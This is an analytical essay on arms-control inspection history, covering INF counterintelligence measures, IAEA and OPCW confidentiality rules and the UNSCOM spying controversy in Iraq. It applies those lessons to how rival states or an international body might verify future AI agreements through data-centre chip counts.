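OSIA had five months to prepare for inspections at Magna and no precedent to follow. The Pentagon later had a standing programme for preparing sites, the Defense Treaty Inspection Readiness Program, which could draw on the Defense Intelligence Agency for support. Site managers need to know what inspectors are likely to look for, and an intelligence agency is an obvious place to ask.

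### Protecting the inspectors from recruitment

Hosts could also try to learn from their guests. OSIA judged that most inspectors were at little risk of being recruited by the Soviets, because their teams kept together and stayed only a day or two. The Soviets had more opportunity at Votkinsk, where Americans lived.

In the spring of 1988, Ritter drew up the plan for protecting them, with the approval of Curran, the FBI man at OSIA. Anyone posted to Votkinsk could be given a random polygraph (lie-detector) test, and three extra counterintelligence officers would take turns serving at the site. The Secretary of Defense had already approved the plan when Colonel Englund returned from a trip and learned of it.

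Englund was furious, and in Lajoie's office he called the plan lunacy and counterproductive. Curran defended it as sound and necessary. Ritter, who was in the room, does not give Englund's reasons in detail, but we can guess them from how Englund ran Votkinsk, where he relied on patient dealings with Soviet officials and held his own inspectors to realistic schedules. Inspectors given random lie-detector tests would have learned that their own agency suspected them. Soviet officials who learned that some inspectors were really counterintelligence officers might have trusted the rest less.

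Lajoie compromised. The Secretary had ordered a polygraph programme, so there would be one, but Lajoie would take a test himself and then quietly shut it down. Englund got the three extra officers on condition that he chose them and they answered to him. One was Ritter, whom he sent with the advance party under orders to keep his "eyes open," his "mouth shut" and his "brain on."

Ritter is the only source for this story, and he admired Englund. It is plausible, though, because it makes Ritter look rather foolish. But the protection it describes had a gap. From the autumn of 1988, up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. They included technicians, linguists and chefs, and some stayed far longer than the officers in charge. Sanders, for example, was spending her second Thanksgiving there when she wrote her letter. If the Soviets wanted to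 cultivate someone, a lonely technician on 12-hour shifts was a more promising target than a colonel who rotated home every few weeks.

The remaining precautions were simpler. The Federation of American Scientists notes that inspectors worked in pairs. This made it harder for an inspector to talk privately with a Soviet official. The Soviets also insisted on escorts, which made casual friendships less likely but meant that the Soviet government picked the people Americans met most often.

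### Which controls worked?

After the first year of inspections, the Los Angeles Times (1989) concluded that inspectors could carry out the agreed procedures without infringing on the host's security. Lajoie told the newspaper it had been "a good start." His view was reasonable, but he spoke eight months before the CargoScan stand-off, and most inspections until then had relied on tape measures.

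The size rules were probably the most effective control because they did not depend on the inspectors' good intentions or an escort's alertness. A host could also work out before the team landed which crates the inspectors would not be allowed to open. The fence at Magna had the same advantages. Sharing photographs worked for a similar reason, since each government had a copy of every photograph the other took home.

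Equipment checks were also effective, but a host could use them to obstruct. The Soviets' objections to CargoScan may all have been sincere, but together they let three missiles leave unscanned. The Americans could look inside only the first canister, so they had to rely on outside measurements and the Soviets' word for the other two. It is unlikely that either held an SS-20, given the American inspectors at the gate and the world's attention on the factory, but the measurements alone could not rule it out.

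It is harder to judge how well escorts and travel permits worked. They kept inspectors from wandering off, but a host would not necessarily know if an inspector had learned something useful from a place he was allowed to be. It is also unclear how much the CargoScan images revealed about the SS-25. The official history does not specify the technical changes that satisfied the Soviets in March 1990, and the United States would have had reason to keep secret anything its analysts learned from the images beyond the length of the second stage.

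## Why are international inspectors expected to be impartial?

American and Soviet hosts relied on fences, size rules and escorts because they could not control what inspectors told their own governments. A standing international inspectorate is supposed to reduce this worry because its inspectors answer to an organisation rather than to their home governments. Its rules forbid them to take orders from home or pass on what they learn. But some treaties with many members have used national inspectors, and international bodies rely on national intelligence agencies for clues about hidden weapons. The UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, which former INF inspectors helped to set up, showed how hard it is to accept this help and stay independent.

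### No instructions from home

Article 100 of the United Nations Charter forbids UN staff to "seek or receive instructions from any government" or any other outside authority, and forbids governments to try to influence the staff. A UN inspector would therefore break the Charter by asking the Pentagon for orders, which an American INF inspector could do as part of his job.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has the same ban in its Statute. *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco 1991) describes the confidentiality rules that go with it. IAEA staff may not disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn through their work. Under the agency's model agreement with countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, the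 agency may not communicate what it learns to any state. An INF inspector, by contrast, could disclose what he learned if his own government allowed it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, also bars its inspectors from taking instructions from governments. Greco studied a 1991 draft of its confidentiality rules. Every employee would have to sign a secrecy agreement and keep to it after leaving. Inspectors were to collect only the information they needed. A proposed classification system had four levels: information for the public, information for member states, information for the organisation's staff, and information that could not leave the inspected factory.

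These duties also apply to people on loan from a government. These people do not represent the governments that lent them, according to the version of the standards of conduct for international civil servants that the UN's telecommunications agency issued to its staff (ITU, 2017).

| | INF Treaty and START | International inspectorates |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The inspecting government | The international organisation |
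| Nationality | Citizens of the inspecting Party only | Citizens of many member states |
| Duty of confidence | Owed to the inspecting government, which can permit disclosure | Owed to the organisation, and meant to protect the inspected state |
| Who receives the findings | The inspecting government, with a copy for the host | The organisation, which decides under its rules what to tell its members |
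| Remedy for abuse | The host can have the inspector removed | The head of the organisation can discipline the inspector and, under some treaties, waive immunity |

The last row reflects a difference in who protects an inspector. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a 1996 agreement that has not entered into force, lets the Director-General waive an inspector's immunity, whereas under the INF Treaty only the inspector's own government could. Under the Protocol, a host that suspects an inspector of spying can therefore appeal to someone other than the government he may have been spying for.

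### Why the rules differ

Most countries that the IAEA inspects never get to inspect other countries. The agency made 2,499 inspections at 670 facilities in 1997, according to Rich Hooper, a former IAEA official, in *Disarmament Forum* (1999), a journal of the UN's disarmament research institute. Most of these inspections were in countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Canada, for example, received so many that some critics thought the agency was wasting its effort there. If an inspector had passed Canadian secrets to his home government, Canada could not have sent a team to that government's plants in return, or restricted its inspectors as Moscow could restrict the Americans. The ban on inspectors taking outside instructions partly makes up for this.

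International inspectors also have to convince people who were not there. An American INF team's report mainly had to satisfy officials in Washington. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where governments friendly to the accused may have to agree on a response. Those governments would probably dismiss the report if they thought the inspectors worked for a hostile power. Hooper compares safeguards inspectors to independent financial auditors, whose work is meant to give the public confidence in a company's accounts.

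Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, made a similar argument in the same issue. He wrote that the two sides in bilateral inspections start from a shared wish to accomplish something, while states that accept an international inspectorate want to reassure the whole world. He thought inspectors loyal to an impartial organisation could provide that reassurance better than national ones. He was describing the merits of his own agency and offered no evidence that governments trusted its findings more. Still, a third country would probably give less weight to a report by one side's officers about the other.

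Confidentiality also matters more when an organisation has many members. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union mainly had to worry about what the United States might learn. A body with a hundred members may include the host's worst enemy and the home country of its main commercial competitor. Greco reports that the chemical industry insisted on protection for its trade secrets during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some developing countries cited leaks of military secrets as a reason to resist intrusive inspections, and the US government was also having doubts about inspections it could not refuse.

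Secrecy also has a drawback. By 1991 the IAEA had faced few accusations of misconduct by its staff, and none very serious in Greco's view. Critics complained more loudly that it told the public too little. One of the main reasons for having an inspectorate is to persuade outsiders that a treaty is working, and it can't do much to persuade them if it reveals almost nothing.

### National inspectors in a European treaty

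The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (the CFE Treaty), signed in November 1990, limited the tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons of the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries. It had many members but no international inspectorate. Each country sent and controlled its own inspection teams, although the treaty's *Protocol on Inspection* allowed a team to include citizens of other member states.

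Like the INF rule, the CFE confidentiality rule favoured the inspecting country, because nobody could publicly disclose what inspectors had found without that country's consent. The rule covered only public disclosure, so a West European government could apparently share its findings with Washington in private. CFE inspectors could also bring binoculars, laptops and their own video cameras, while INF inspectors had to ask an escort to take photographs for them.

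A host country could also strike any name from another country's list of inspectors, at any time and without giving a reason. It could keep inspectors away from "sensitive points" and out of places accessible only through doors no more than two metres wide. The door rule worked like the INF size rules, because a tank could not fit through such a narrow door.

Each country had to accept only a limited number of inspections, so allies could have protected one another by using up the quota on friendly visits. This is probably why the protocol limited a country to five inspections a year of any one member of its own alliance. The protocol also let a host refuse to give more than half of its yearly quota to one inspecting country.

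The treaty's members accepted national inspectors largely because they all had the right to send them, and they refused inspectors where that right would have been unequal. Greco writes that the United States wanted inspectors to monitor arms factories, but France and Britain objected. The treaty covered only territory from the Atlantic to the Urals, so British and French factories would have been open to inspection while those in North America and in the Soviet Union east of the Urals stayed closed. This dispute suggests that countries' willingness to tolerate each other's officers depends more on reciprocity than on the number of members.

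### Intelligence from governments

International inspectors also need help from national intelligence agencies. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that the two make up for each other's weaknesses. Governments regard an inspectorate as legitimate and let it into their sites, where it can check declared activities and test accusations of cheating. Intelligence agencies have no such access, but they are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of a secret programme. Inspectors can follow up these signs only if the agencies share them.

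James Acton, who works on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that arms control agreements generally allow this sharing, though it is controversial. He thinks it has become more common, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He accepts that it creates risks for the agencies and the inspectors, but considers it critical to verification and wants more of it.

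The IAEA's experience in Iraq supports him. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material but badly underestimated its weapons programme. Hooper explains that the safeguards of the time could show that a country's declaration was correct, but not that it was complete.

The main danger for an intelligence agency is that a leak will expose a source. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control* (2001), Paul Hatt says national agencies will always begrudge sharing secrets with international bodies. Agencies that do not trust the inspectors send nothing, or send material with the useful parts removed or a political slant added. Hatt was a British defence official and a commissioner of the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council created in 1991 to disarm Iraq.

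Inspectors may end up investigating whatever a government wants them to. A critic quoted in LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* wanted the IAEA's board to set rules for handling intelligence. The critic warned that governments could otherwise misuse intelligence to undermine the agency's independence, and cited Iraq, Iran and Syria as examples.

Intelligence sharing also has to go both ways. Suppose a government tells inspectors that a defector saw missile parts in a certain warehouse, but they find only tractors there. Unless they report this back, the government will not learn that its defector is unreliable and may send them to other sites he names. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, argued that such exchanges had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s. But this feedback requires inspectors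 to tell one government what they saw in another country. UNSCOM could do this more easily than the IAEA, whose model agreement bans such disclosures.

Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, described its use of intelligence in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Iraq* (2002). More than 30 governments gave it intelligence, but fewer than five did so regularly. A Canadian and then a Briton ran the unit that assessed this information. Both had worked in their countries' military intelligence, and Ekeus thought any successor should also come from Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand because Washington trusted those countries' agencies. An intelligence background, which the INF Treaty had merely allowed inspectors to have, was close to a requirement for this UN job.

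UNSCOM also relied on American U-2 spy planes, which flew over Iraq with UN markings. UNSCOM chose what they photographed and owned the pictures, but could not share them with other governments without American approval. It had only two photo interpreters of its own, so it needed Americans to screen the images first, and Israeli interpreters also helped. Iraq had fired missiles at Israel during the Gulf War, so its government had good reason to fear that information from the inspections would reach an enemy, even if everyone followed the rules.

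Hatt expected intelligence analysts to stay in touch with their old agencies, which could be useful. He wanted the inspectorate to pay their salaries if possible, so that they knew whom they worked for. He also advised its leaders to allow for the analysts' national loyalties when reading their work. This is more realistic than expecting analysts to forget their former colleagues, and Article 100 forbids them to take instructions from a government but not to talk to one.

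### From Votkinsk to Baghdad

The Security Council set up UNSCOM in April 1991, after an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Its job was to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Douglas Englund, who had led the first American team at Votkinsk, became UNSCOM's director of operations, and Thomas Brock, an INF team leader, became his principal operations officer. According to Ritter's account in Truthdig, OSIA had asked both men to prepare for UN inspections before the war's aftermath was settled, and Englund recruited Ritter at a party that summer to help set up an intelligence unit. The three shared an apartment near the UN in New York, where they argued about inspections.

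UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq followed the model of the INF Treaty. Iraq would declare its weapons, and separate teams would check the declarations. But the Soviet Union had negotiated and signed the treaty, while Iraq had accepted inspections after losing a war. Unlike the Soviets, Iraq had no inspectors in the United States. It also had much more to hide, and soon began giving UNSCOM false and incomplete declarations.

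Economic sanctions on Iraq were supposed to end if it disarmed. Hatt thinks this all-or-nothing offer soon stopped working, and that the Security Council should have lifted sanctions in stages, each in return for a specific step by Iraq. Ritter adds that Washington cared less about disarming Iraq than about removing its ruler, Saddam Hussein. If Iraqi officials believed this, they had little reason to think honest declarations would help them.

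Englund hoped to win Iraq's cooperation by showing that the inspectors were professional and independent, especially of the United States. He had taken roughly the same approach with the Soviets at Votkinsk. But he and Brock were still American officers. Ritter says US intelligence officials thought the two men ultimately answered to Washington, a view contrary to the rules on seconded staff.

In November 1991, by Ritter's account, the CIA accused Englund and Brock of being patsies for the Iraqis, and General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took their side. The following month the CIA proposed a huge inspection, staffed heavily with American special forces, to look for missiles it believed Iraq still had. Englund and Brock suspected that one aim was to provoke Iraq into ending the inspections so the war could resume. They could not stop the inspection, but Englund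 got control of it and put a Norwegian colonel in charge. The inspection found nothing. OSIA recalled Brock at the end of December, and he was forced to retire. Englund left a few months later, though UNSCOM soon hired him back to run its field operations from Bahrain.

Ritter is the only witness to most of this, and he was a friend of the two men he defends. Ekeus led UNSCOM throughout these months, but his chapter on intelligence does not mention a clash with the CIA. Powell's papers or the CIA's files might settle the matter. The general situation is believable, since Englund and Brock did have two employers with different aims. Ritter's claims about the CIA's motives are harder to accept, because he could only have known those motives at second hand.

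Ritter's own account also supports the CIA more than he acknowledges. In March 1992 Iraq admitted that it had left nearly 100 ballistic missiles and six mobile launchers out of its first declarations, and said it had secretly destroyed weapons the previous summer. The CIA may therefore have been right that Iraq had hidden missiles but wrong that it still had them in December. Ritter credits the admission to the inspectors' professionalism. However, it came soon after the inspection that the CIA had demanded and Englund had opposed, so pressure may have contributed as much as professionalism.

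### The listening devices

In January 1999, leaked reports revealed that the United States had used UNSCOM as cover for its own spying. The *Los Angeles Times* editorial *Justified Spying* accepted the main claim, though it admitted that details were obscure, and said the spying had gone on for some months. An American member of the inspection team had apparently planted listening devices in Iraq. Washington gave the inspectors some of what it learned and kept the rest, which apparently helped it choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes on Iraq.

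Eavesdropping had begun as part of UNSCOM's own work. Ekeus writes that the inspectors started using listening equipment in 1996 because they suspected Iraq of moving banned items around the country ahead of them. This required close cooperation from friendly governments, and Ekeus says there were some "clumsy efforts" to use the system for other purposes. He thinks these efforts harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gave the culprit, whom he does not name, nothing of value. His claim that the spying was worthless conflicts with the reports about bombing targets, but he left in July 1997 and may not have known what happened later. He also had some reason to play down a scandal that had started under his leadership.

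Ekeus therefore supports Ritter's complaint that somebody misused the inspections, but not his much broader claim that the CIA worked its way into "every facet" of UNSCOM and corrupted it. Hatt does not support the broader claim either, and calls Ritter's 1999 book colourful and at times lurid. He agrees that UNSCOM lost its way towards the end, but blames its new leaders, who sometimes seemed to want to solve all of Iraq's problems and not just those in their mandate. As an official of America's closest ally, Hatt may have been inclined to judge the United States leniently. There is good evidence that a government, identified in press reports as the United States, used UNSCOM for its own spying, but much weaker evidence that the CIA controlled the inspections.

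### Did spying destroy UNSCOM?

Joseph Cirincione, in the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace collection, argues that UNSCOM's closeness to Washington and its reported part in espionage lost it the Security Council's support and hastened its end. UNSCOM needed Russia, France and China to believe its reports and act on them. Once those countries could say that it worked for American intelligence, they had an excuse not to. Iraq had long made the same accusation, and the spying gave it substance.

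But the Council had been badly divided since the mid-1990s, as Cirincione himself points out. Iraq had used trade deals to win over some members, and the American and British air strikes angered others. Well before the spying stories appeared, Iraq had announced that it would not readmit the inspectors. The revelations probably made it much harder to revive UNSCOM, but they came too late to explain why the inspections stopped.

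The *Los Angeles Times* editorial argued instead that inspectors and Americans shared the goal of finding and destroying dangerous weapons, which "does not require 'impartiality'" but an unwavering commitment to finding them. It added that because Iraq had hidden its weapons from the start, the inspectors were entitled to use every available means of intelligence.

This argument is persuasive about how inspectors should treat a state that cheats. UNSCOM did not have to be neutral on whether Iraq should keep its chemical weapons, because the Security Council had already decided it should not. Secret help from governments also produced results. By the British government's count, which Hatt repeats, UNSCOM destroyed 48 Scud missiles and 690 tonnes of chemical agents, and got rid of more weapons than the coalition's bombing had in 1991.

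The argument fails for the information that Washington kept for itself. The Security Council had not given UNSCOM a mandate to help choose bombing targets. Inspectors can be firmly committed to disarming a country and still use their access only for that purpose. Impartiality in this narrower sense was still necessary in Iraq, arguably more so than elsewhere, because Iraq could not inspect anyone in return and some governments on the Council were willing to take its side.

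The Council seems to have drawn this conclusion too. In December 1999, its Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) and specified that the staff would be international civil servants subject to Article 100. Hans Blix, the new chairman, took steps to keep them independent, and some senior inspectors wanted to stop giving information to governments altogether.

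The Institute for Science and International Security thought this would go too far. It distinguished between sharing relevant findings under controlled procedures, which helps inspectors, and letting governments use inspections for missions outside the mandate, which is spying. The distinction is sensible but hard to enforce if a government supplies the equipment. UNSCOM could read its inspectors' reports before passing them on, but it had far less control over a listening system it could not run without a government's help.

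## Could AI agreements rely on inspectors from rival states?

Under an AI agreement, rival governments could send their own officials to inspect each other's data centres, the buildings where companies train and run AI systems on specialised chips. Or they could leave inspections to an international body. Current proposals draw heavily on the US–Soviet treaties, but some leave open who would employ the inspectors.

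One of these is MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that thinks powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. It condenses a 2024 technical paper on how governments could check an agreement to halt or limit AI development. The simplest method it covers is a visit by "international inspectors," who would count the chips in a data centre, look for tampering, audit security and set up cameras, "perhaps via an arrangement like the START nuclear weapons treaty." START inspectors were officials of the governments that sent them, so "international" could mean government officials or the staff of an international organisation. MIRI does not discuss inspectors' nationality or past careers. It says visits could begin almost immediately, whereas chips that report their own location would first need better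 protection against tampering.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, allow for "national or international inspectors." They see New START as a useful precedent because it had a small number of tightly structured visits, mostly to count hardware. But the inspectors they propose would also read chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs at data centres, and might review code and interview key staff at AI companies. Whether rivals could accept each other's officials depends largely on which of these tasks an agreement requires.

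### The Uppsala figures

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, makes the clearest case for one kind of inspector. Uppsala University in Sweden published the paper in June 2026. It grew out of a two-day event that April, where about 60 arms control professionals, young researchers and graduate students worked with the university's arms control data. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms, the arrangements for checking that members keep to a treaty, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

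Treaty inspectors can be party-on-party, meaning that one member state inspects another, or institutional, meaning that they work for an organisation that the treaty creates or one that already exists. Among the treaties studied, bilateral ones used party-on-party inspectors 95 percent of the time and institutional inspectors 4.9 percent of the time. In treaties with more members, the institutional share was 47.4 percent.

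Their explanation is partly practical. If every member of a treaty inspects every other, two countries need two sets of visits, but twenty need 380. A neutral staff avoids this, and governments find it harder to dismiss its findings as political. The three therefore conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs a new inspectorate, and that history strongly supports this.

The figures support the first half of the pattern better than the second. Two countries have rarely brought in an organisation to inspect them. But 47.4 percent is less than half, so larger groups of countries apparently chose national inspectors slightly more often than institutional ones, as the members of the CFE Treaty did. The post also gives percentages without counts, and 4.9 percent could be as few as two cases out of 41. Many of the bilateral treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the data partly reflect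 the habits of those two governments. The data also show what governments chose, which may not be what worked best.

The proposed inspectorate would copy much of its structure from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and has experience working with industry. However, it would rely first on remote monitoring, using electricity data, chip export records, patterns of rented computing use and readings volunteered by companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutional inspectors had used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as party-on-party inspectors. Teams would visit the largest sites routinely, and others when the data looked odd or a member requested a visit.

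Unusual computing activity could also trigger an inspection automatically, without any government making an accusation. The three want this because governments have tended not to demand special inspections of countries with a powerful friend. This is a sensible solution, but the United States and China are powerful themselves, and either could refuse to let inspectors in. The threshold for unusual activity would also be hard to set, since every false alarm would send inspectors into a sensitive building unnecessarily.

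The design that the three call a hybrid mixes methods of monitoring, not kinds of inspector. Anyone the new organisation sent into a data centre would presumably be on its staff. The three set aside the question of whether the United States and China would ever agree to such a treaty.

### A chip count under INF-style rules

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two rival states agree to limit the number of advanced chips in each listed data centre and copy the INF inspection rules. One state declares a company-owned site with 200 racks, the tall cabinets that hold the chips. Each rack contains 72 chips, for a total of 14,400.

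The other state sends ten inspectors. They land, name the site and arrive there within nine hours. The hosts then give them a floor plan and a list of the chips' identifying numbers. The inspectors count the racks and pick some at random for an escort to open, then compare the numbers inside with the list. If something does not match, they ask for an explanation and a photograph, and both team chiefs sign the report.

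The inspectors would not need to open every rack. Suppose the host has secretly filled ten of the 200 racks with a more powerful chip that the agreement bans. If the inspectors open 50 racks at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they open 25, the chance falls to about 75 percent. If the host has cheated with only one rack, opening 50 gives them a 25 percent chance of finding it. Each additional rack opened makes cheating riskier but also shows a rival more of the equipment, so negotiators would have to settle on a number, as they did when they allowed eight canister openings a year at Votkinsk.

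| What the inspectors need | What they would see by the way | The INF-style rule that limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Team members who know chips well enough to spot tampering | These people would also recognise a clever cooling system or network layout | Refusal of names. For short visits, though, the host could refuse only people with a past crime, sentence or expulsion. |
| A walk through the halls to count racks | The number of staff, the route of the cables, building work and perhaps customers' names | Escorts, who keep the team on the agreed route but cannot stop people looking around |
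| A view inside the chosen racks | The server design and the makers of other parts | Escorts, who open the rack and could first cover anything that inspectors do not need to see |
| A photograph of any chip that does not match | Labels, screens and machines in the background | Host-operated cameras, with a print for each side |
| A scanner for reading the numbers | A doctored scanner could record radio signals or connect to the host's network | Examined equipment. The host could also pick one of several identical scanners, as the Soviets did with radiation detectors. |

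The INF size rules, probably the host's best protection in 1988, would be little use in an AI agreement. A chip, unlike a missile, fits in a desk drawer, so inspectors could claim a right to look almost anywhere. Negotiators might instead use a room's electricity supply to decide whether inspectors may enter. Large numbers of working chips need a lot of power and cooling, so the host could keep a room shut if its power supply was too weak to run one rack. Inspectors would then miss chips in storage, which the host could install after they left.

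The rules would also bar the host from reading inspectors' papers, so a network engineer could count racks during the day, sketch the cabling in the evening and take the sketch home. The sketch might be valuable, because large training runs need very fast connections between chips, and the cabling shows how many chips can work together. It might also help verify the agreement, if the agreement limited those connections. As with the SS-25 at Votkinsk, the host would have trouble distinguishing verification from collateral collection.

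### What could a rival take home?

An AI model is much easier to steal than the Soviet missiles that American inspectors could measure at Votkinsk. A model's weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and that determine how the model behaves, are stored in files. A rival who copied the files could run the model without paying to train it. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

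An inspector could not memorise a terabyte of model weights, so equipment checks should protect the weights fairly well if inspectors never connect anything to the host's machines. Training methods are harder to protect, because an engineer may need only a few sentences to explain why one training run worked and another failed. The Soviets at Votkinsk seemed to worry less about inspectors' memories than about X-ray images on tape, but what an expert remembered from an AI company could be worth a lot.

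For this reason, interviews and code reviews seem the least suitable jobs for a rival's officials. Wasil and Reed's group wants inspectors to ask key employees about their safety worries, which is a good way to discover a hidden project. But inspectors from a rival government would talk regularly with the engineers that government most wanted to recruit, and could learn which of them were unhappy. INF inspectors, by contrast, mostly talked to escorts the host had chosen.

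Private ownership makes inspection by rival states more complicated. The INF Treaty opened the privately owned Hercules plant to resident Soviet inspectors, but an AI agreement would have to cover many company sites in the United States alone. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare OSIA's work with that of the IAEA and the OPCW, and note that the United States once rejected a way of verifying the ban on biological weapons because it might expose companies' secrets. They expect governments that see greater danger in AI to accept more openness about it. This is plausible, but such governments could also guard their best systems more closely.

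Governments may not know what they would have to declare. In 1988 each side was counting missiles that belonged to its own armed forces. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a column from October 2026, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. The Chinese government has wide powers over its technology companies, but it divides their supervision among several agencies. The column is about an emergency channel rather than inspections, but a government that knows this little about its own companies would struggle to draw up an accurate declaration or brief its escorts on what to protect.

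Some of the computing power is also outside the two countries. Chinese organisations have been renting advanced chips in overseas data centres, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Inspectors who visited only sites in China would not see those chips. The INF Treaty handled a similar problem by including bases in allied countries, but a data centre in a third country may serve customers from both sides, and the host government might want a say in who inspects it.

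The most serious difficulty is that inspectors may need to see what a rival wants to learn. At Votkinsk, the Americans needed to know the length of the missile's second stage, which was of little use to anyone building a missile. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector might therefore have to judge whether an AI model is dangerous, which could mean testing it or reading how the company trained it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, even the least intrusive inspection that catches cheating may reveal too much.

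### Can inspectors check without seeing the software?

The objection is much weaker if an agreement limits only hardware. Inspectors can count chips without turning on a screen, and the count would reveal how much computing power the site has but not the weights, code or training data. Some companies and armed forces may want to keep their computing power secret, but a rival could probably estimate much of it anyway from the size of the building and its electricity supply.

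But inspectors cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are doing. Most chips that run finished models can also train new ones, so a limit on large training runs needs further checks. MIRI describes several that would not expose the software directly. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic from outside, or confirm that the connections between groups of chips were too slow for a large run. The host could also log its chips' work, and both sides could re-run part of it on hardware they trusted. Wasil and Reed's group similarly suggests giving inspectors enough access to rule out a banned training run but not enough to see exactly what the chips were working on.

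MIRI acknowledges that outside measurements are hard to make reliable against a determined cheat, and that present chips may not be secure enough to withstand a well-equipped government. Inspectors would also need temporary access to samples of a site's work to learn what innocent activity looks like. A chip count is the safest check for the host but gives inspectors the least information, and each stronger check either reveals more of the host's work or depends on hardware that engineers have yet to make secure.

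Another argument for national inspectors is that rivals may trust their own officials more than a new organisation. An American official who suspects China of hiding chips will probably want an American to have looked inside the rack. Graham and Ifft similarly doubted that either party to START would accept third-country inspectors. But each government would also host inspections, which gives it a reason to prefer inspectors who owe it a duty of confidence. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union tolerated each other's officers in order to send their own. The United States and China might make the same choice, though they have less practice at it than Washington and Moscow had by the end of START.

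Neither kind of inspectorate could easily avoid using people with intelligence backgrounds. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An international body would have trouble hiring such engineers and might have to borrow experts from governments, as UNSCOM did. A government would probably find many of the people who understood computer networks, spoke the rival's language and would work for a public salary in its intelligence agencies. OSIA drew on intelligence personnel for much the same reason, because it needed Russian speakers who knew the Soviet military.

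### Three possible designs

Governments could also combine the two kinds of inspector. For example, the United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centres, while an international body inspects the other members and receives the signed chip counts from both.

| Design | Trust | Leakage | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | Each rival believes its own inspectors. Other countries have to take the two governments' word. | Inspectors can tell their own government everything they notice. Hosts rely on escorts, equipment checks and the threat of retaliation. | Quick to start, and only two governments have to agree on changes |
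| International | Outsiders are more likely to believe the findings. The two rivals may doubt the staff. | Staff owe a duty of confidence, but they come from many countries and some may be on loan from governments. | Slow to start. Revisions could be quick if members let the organisation update technical rules. |
| Mixed | Rivals can check each other directly, and outsiders see a count that both have signed. | Rival officials enter fewer sites, but two systems have to protect the information. | The bilateral part can start first |

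Bilateral inspections could start much sooner than multilateral ones. The first American inspectors landed in Moscow about five months after the Pentagon created OSIA. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years from signature to come into force, and the nuclear test ban treaty still has not. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months, so an inspectorate that took four years to set up could start work with rules for obsolete chips. Bilateral arrangements can be slow too, as with the delays over the detailed INF procedures and the X-ray machine.

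Bilateral inspections look like the best choice for a first agreement that only limited chips. The task resembles INF work, and most of the controls would carry over if negotiators found a substitute for the size rules. Bilateral inspections seem poorly suited to code reviews, staff interviews or tests of the models themselves, where a rival's official could learn too much just by doing the job properly. An international inspectorate would suit that work better because legal rules would bar its staff from reporting to a rival government, but the Iraq inspections showed that such rules can fail.

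The mixed design would let governments divide the work in this way. Outsiders would also have some reason to believe a chip count signed by both rivals, since each would normally be glad to expose the other's violations. They would have less reason if the two governments had quietly agreed to let each other exceed the limits, so the international body would need the right to visit the same sites at least occasionally.

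### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China, the governments whose choice matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but on easier subjects than inspections. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI and said they were part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

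Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that month and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. An incident might be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would probably need its own technical staff and that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information. Washington and Moscow had a comparable channel in their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which could pass on a warning or announce an inspection but could not check whether a message was true.

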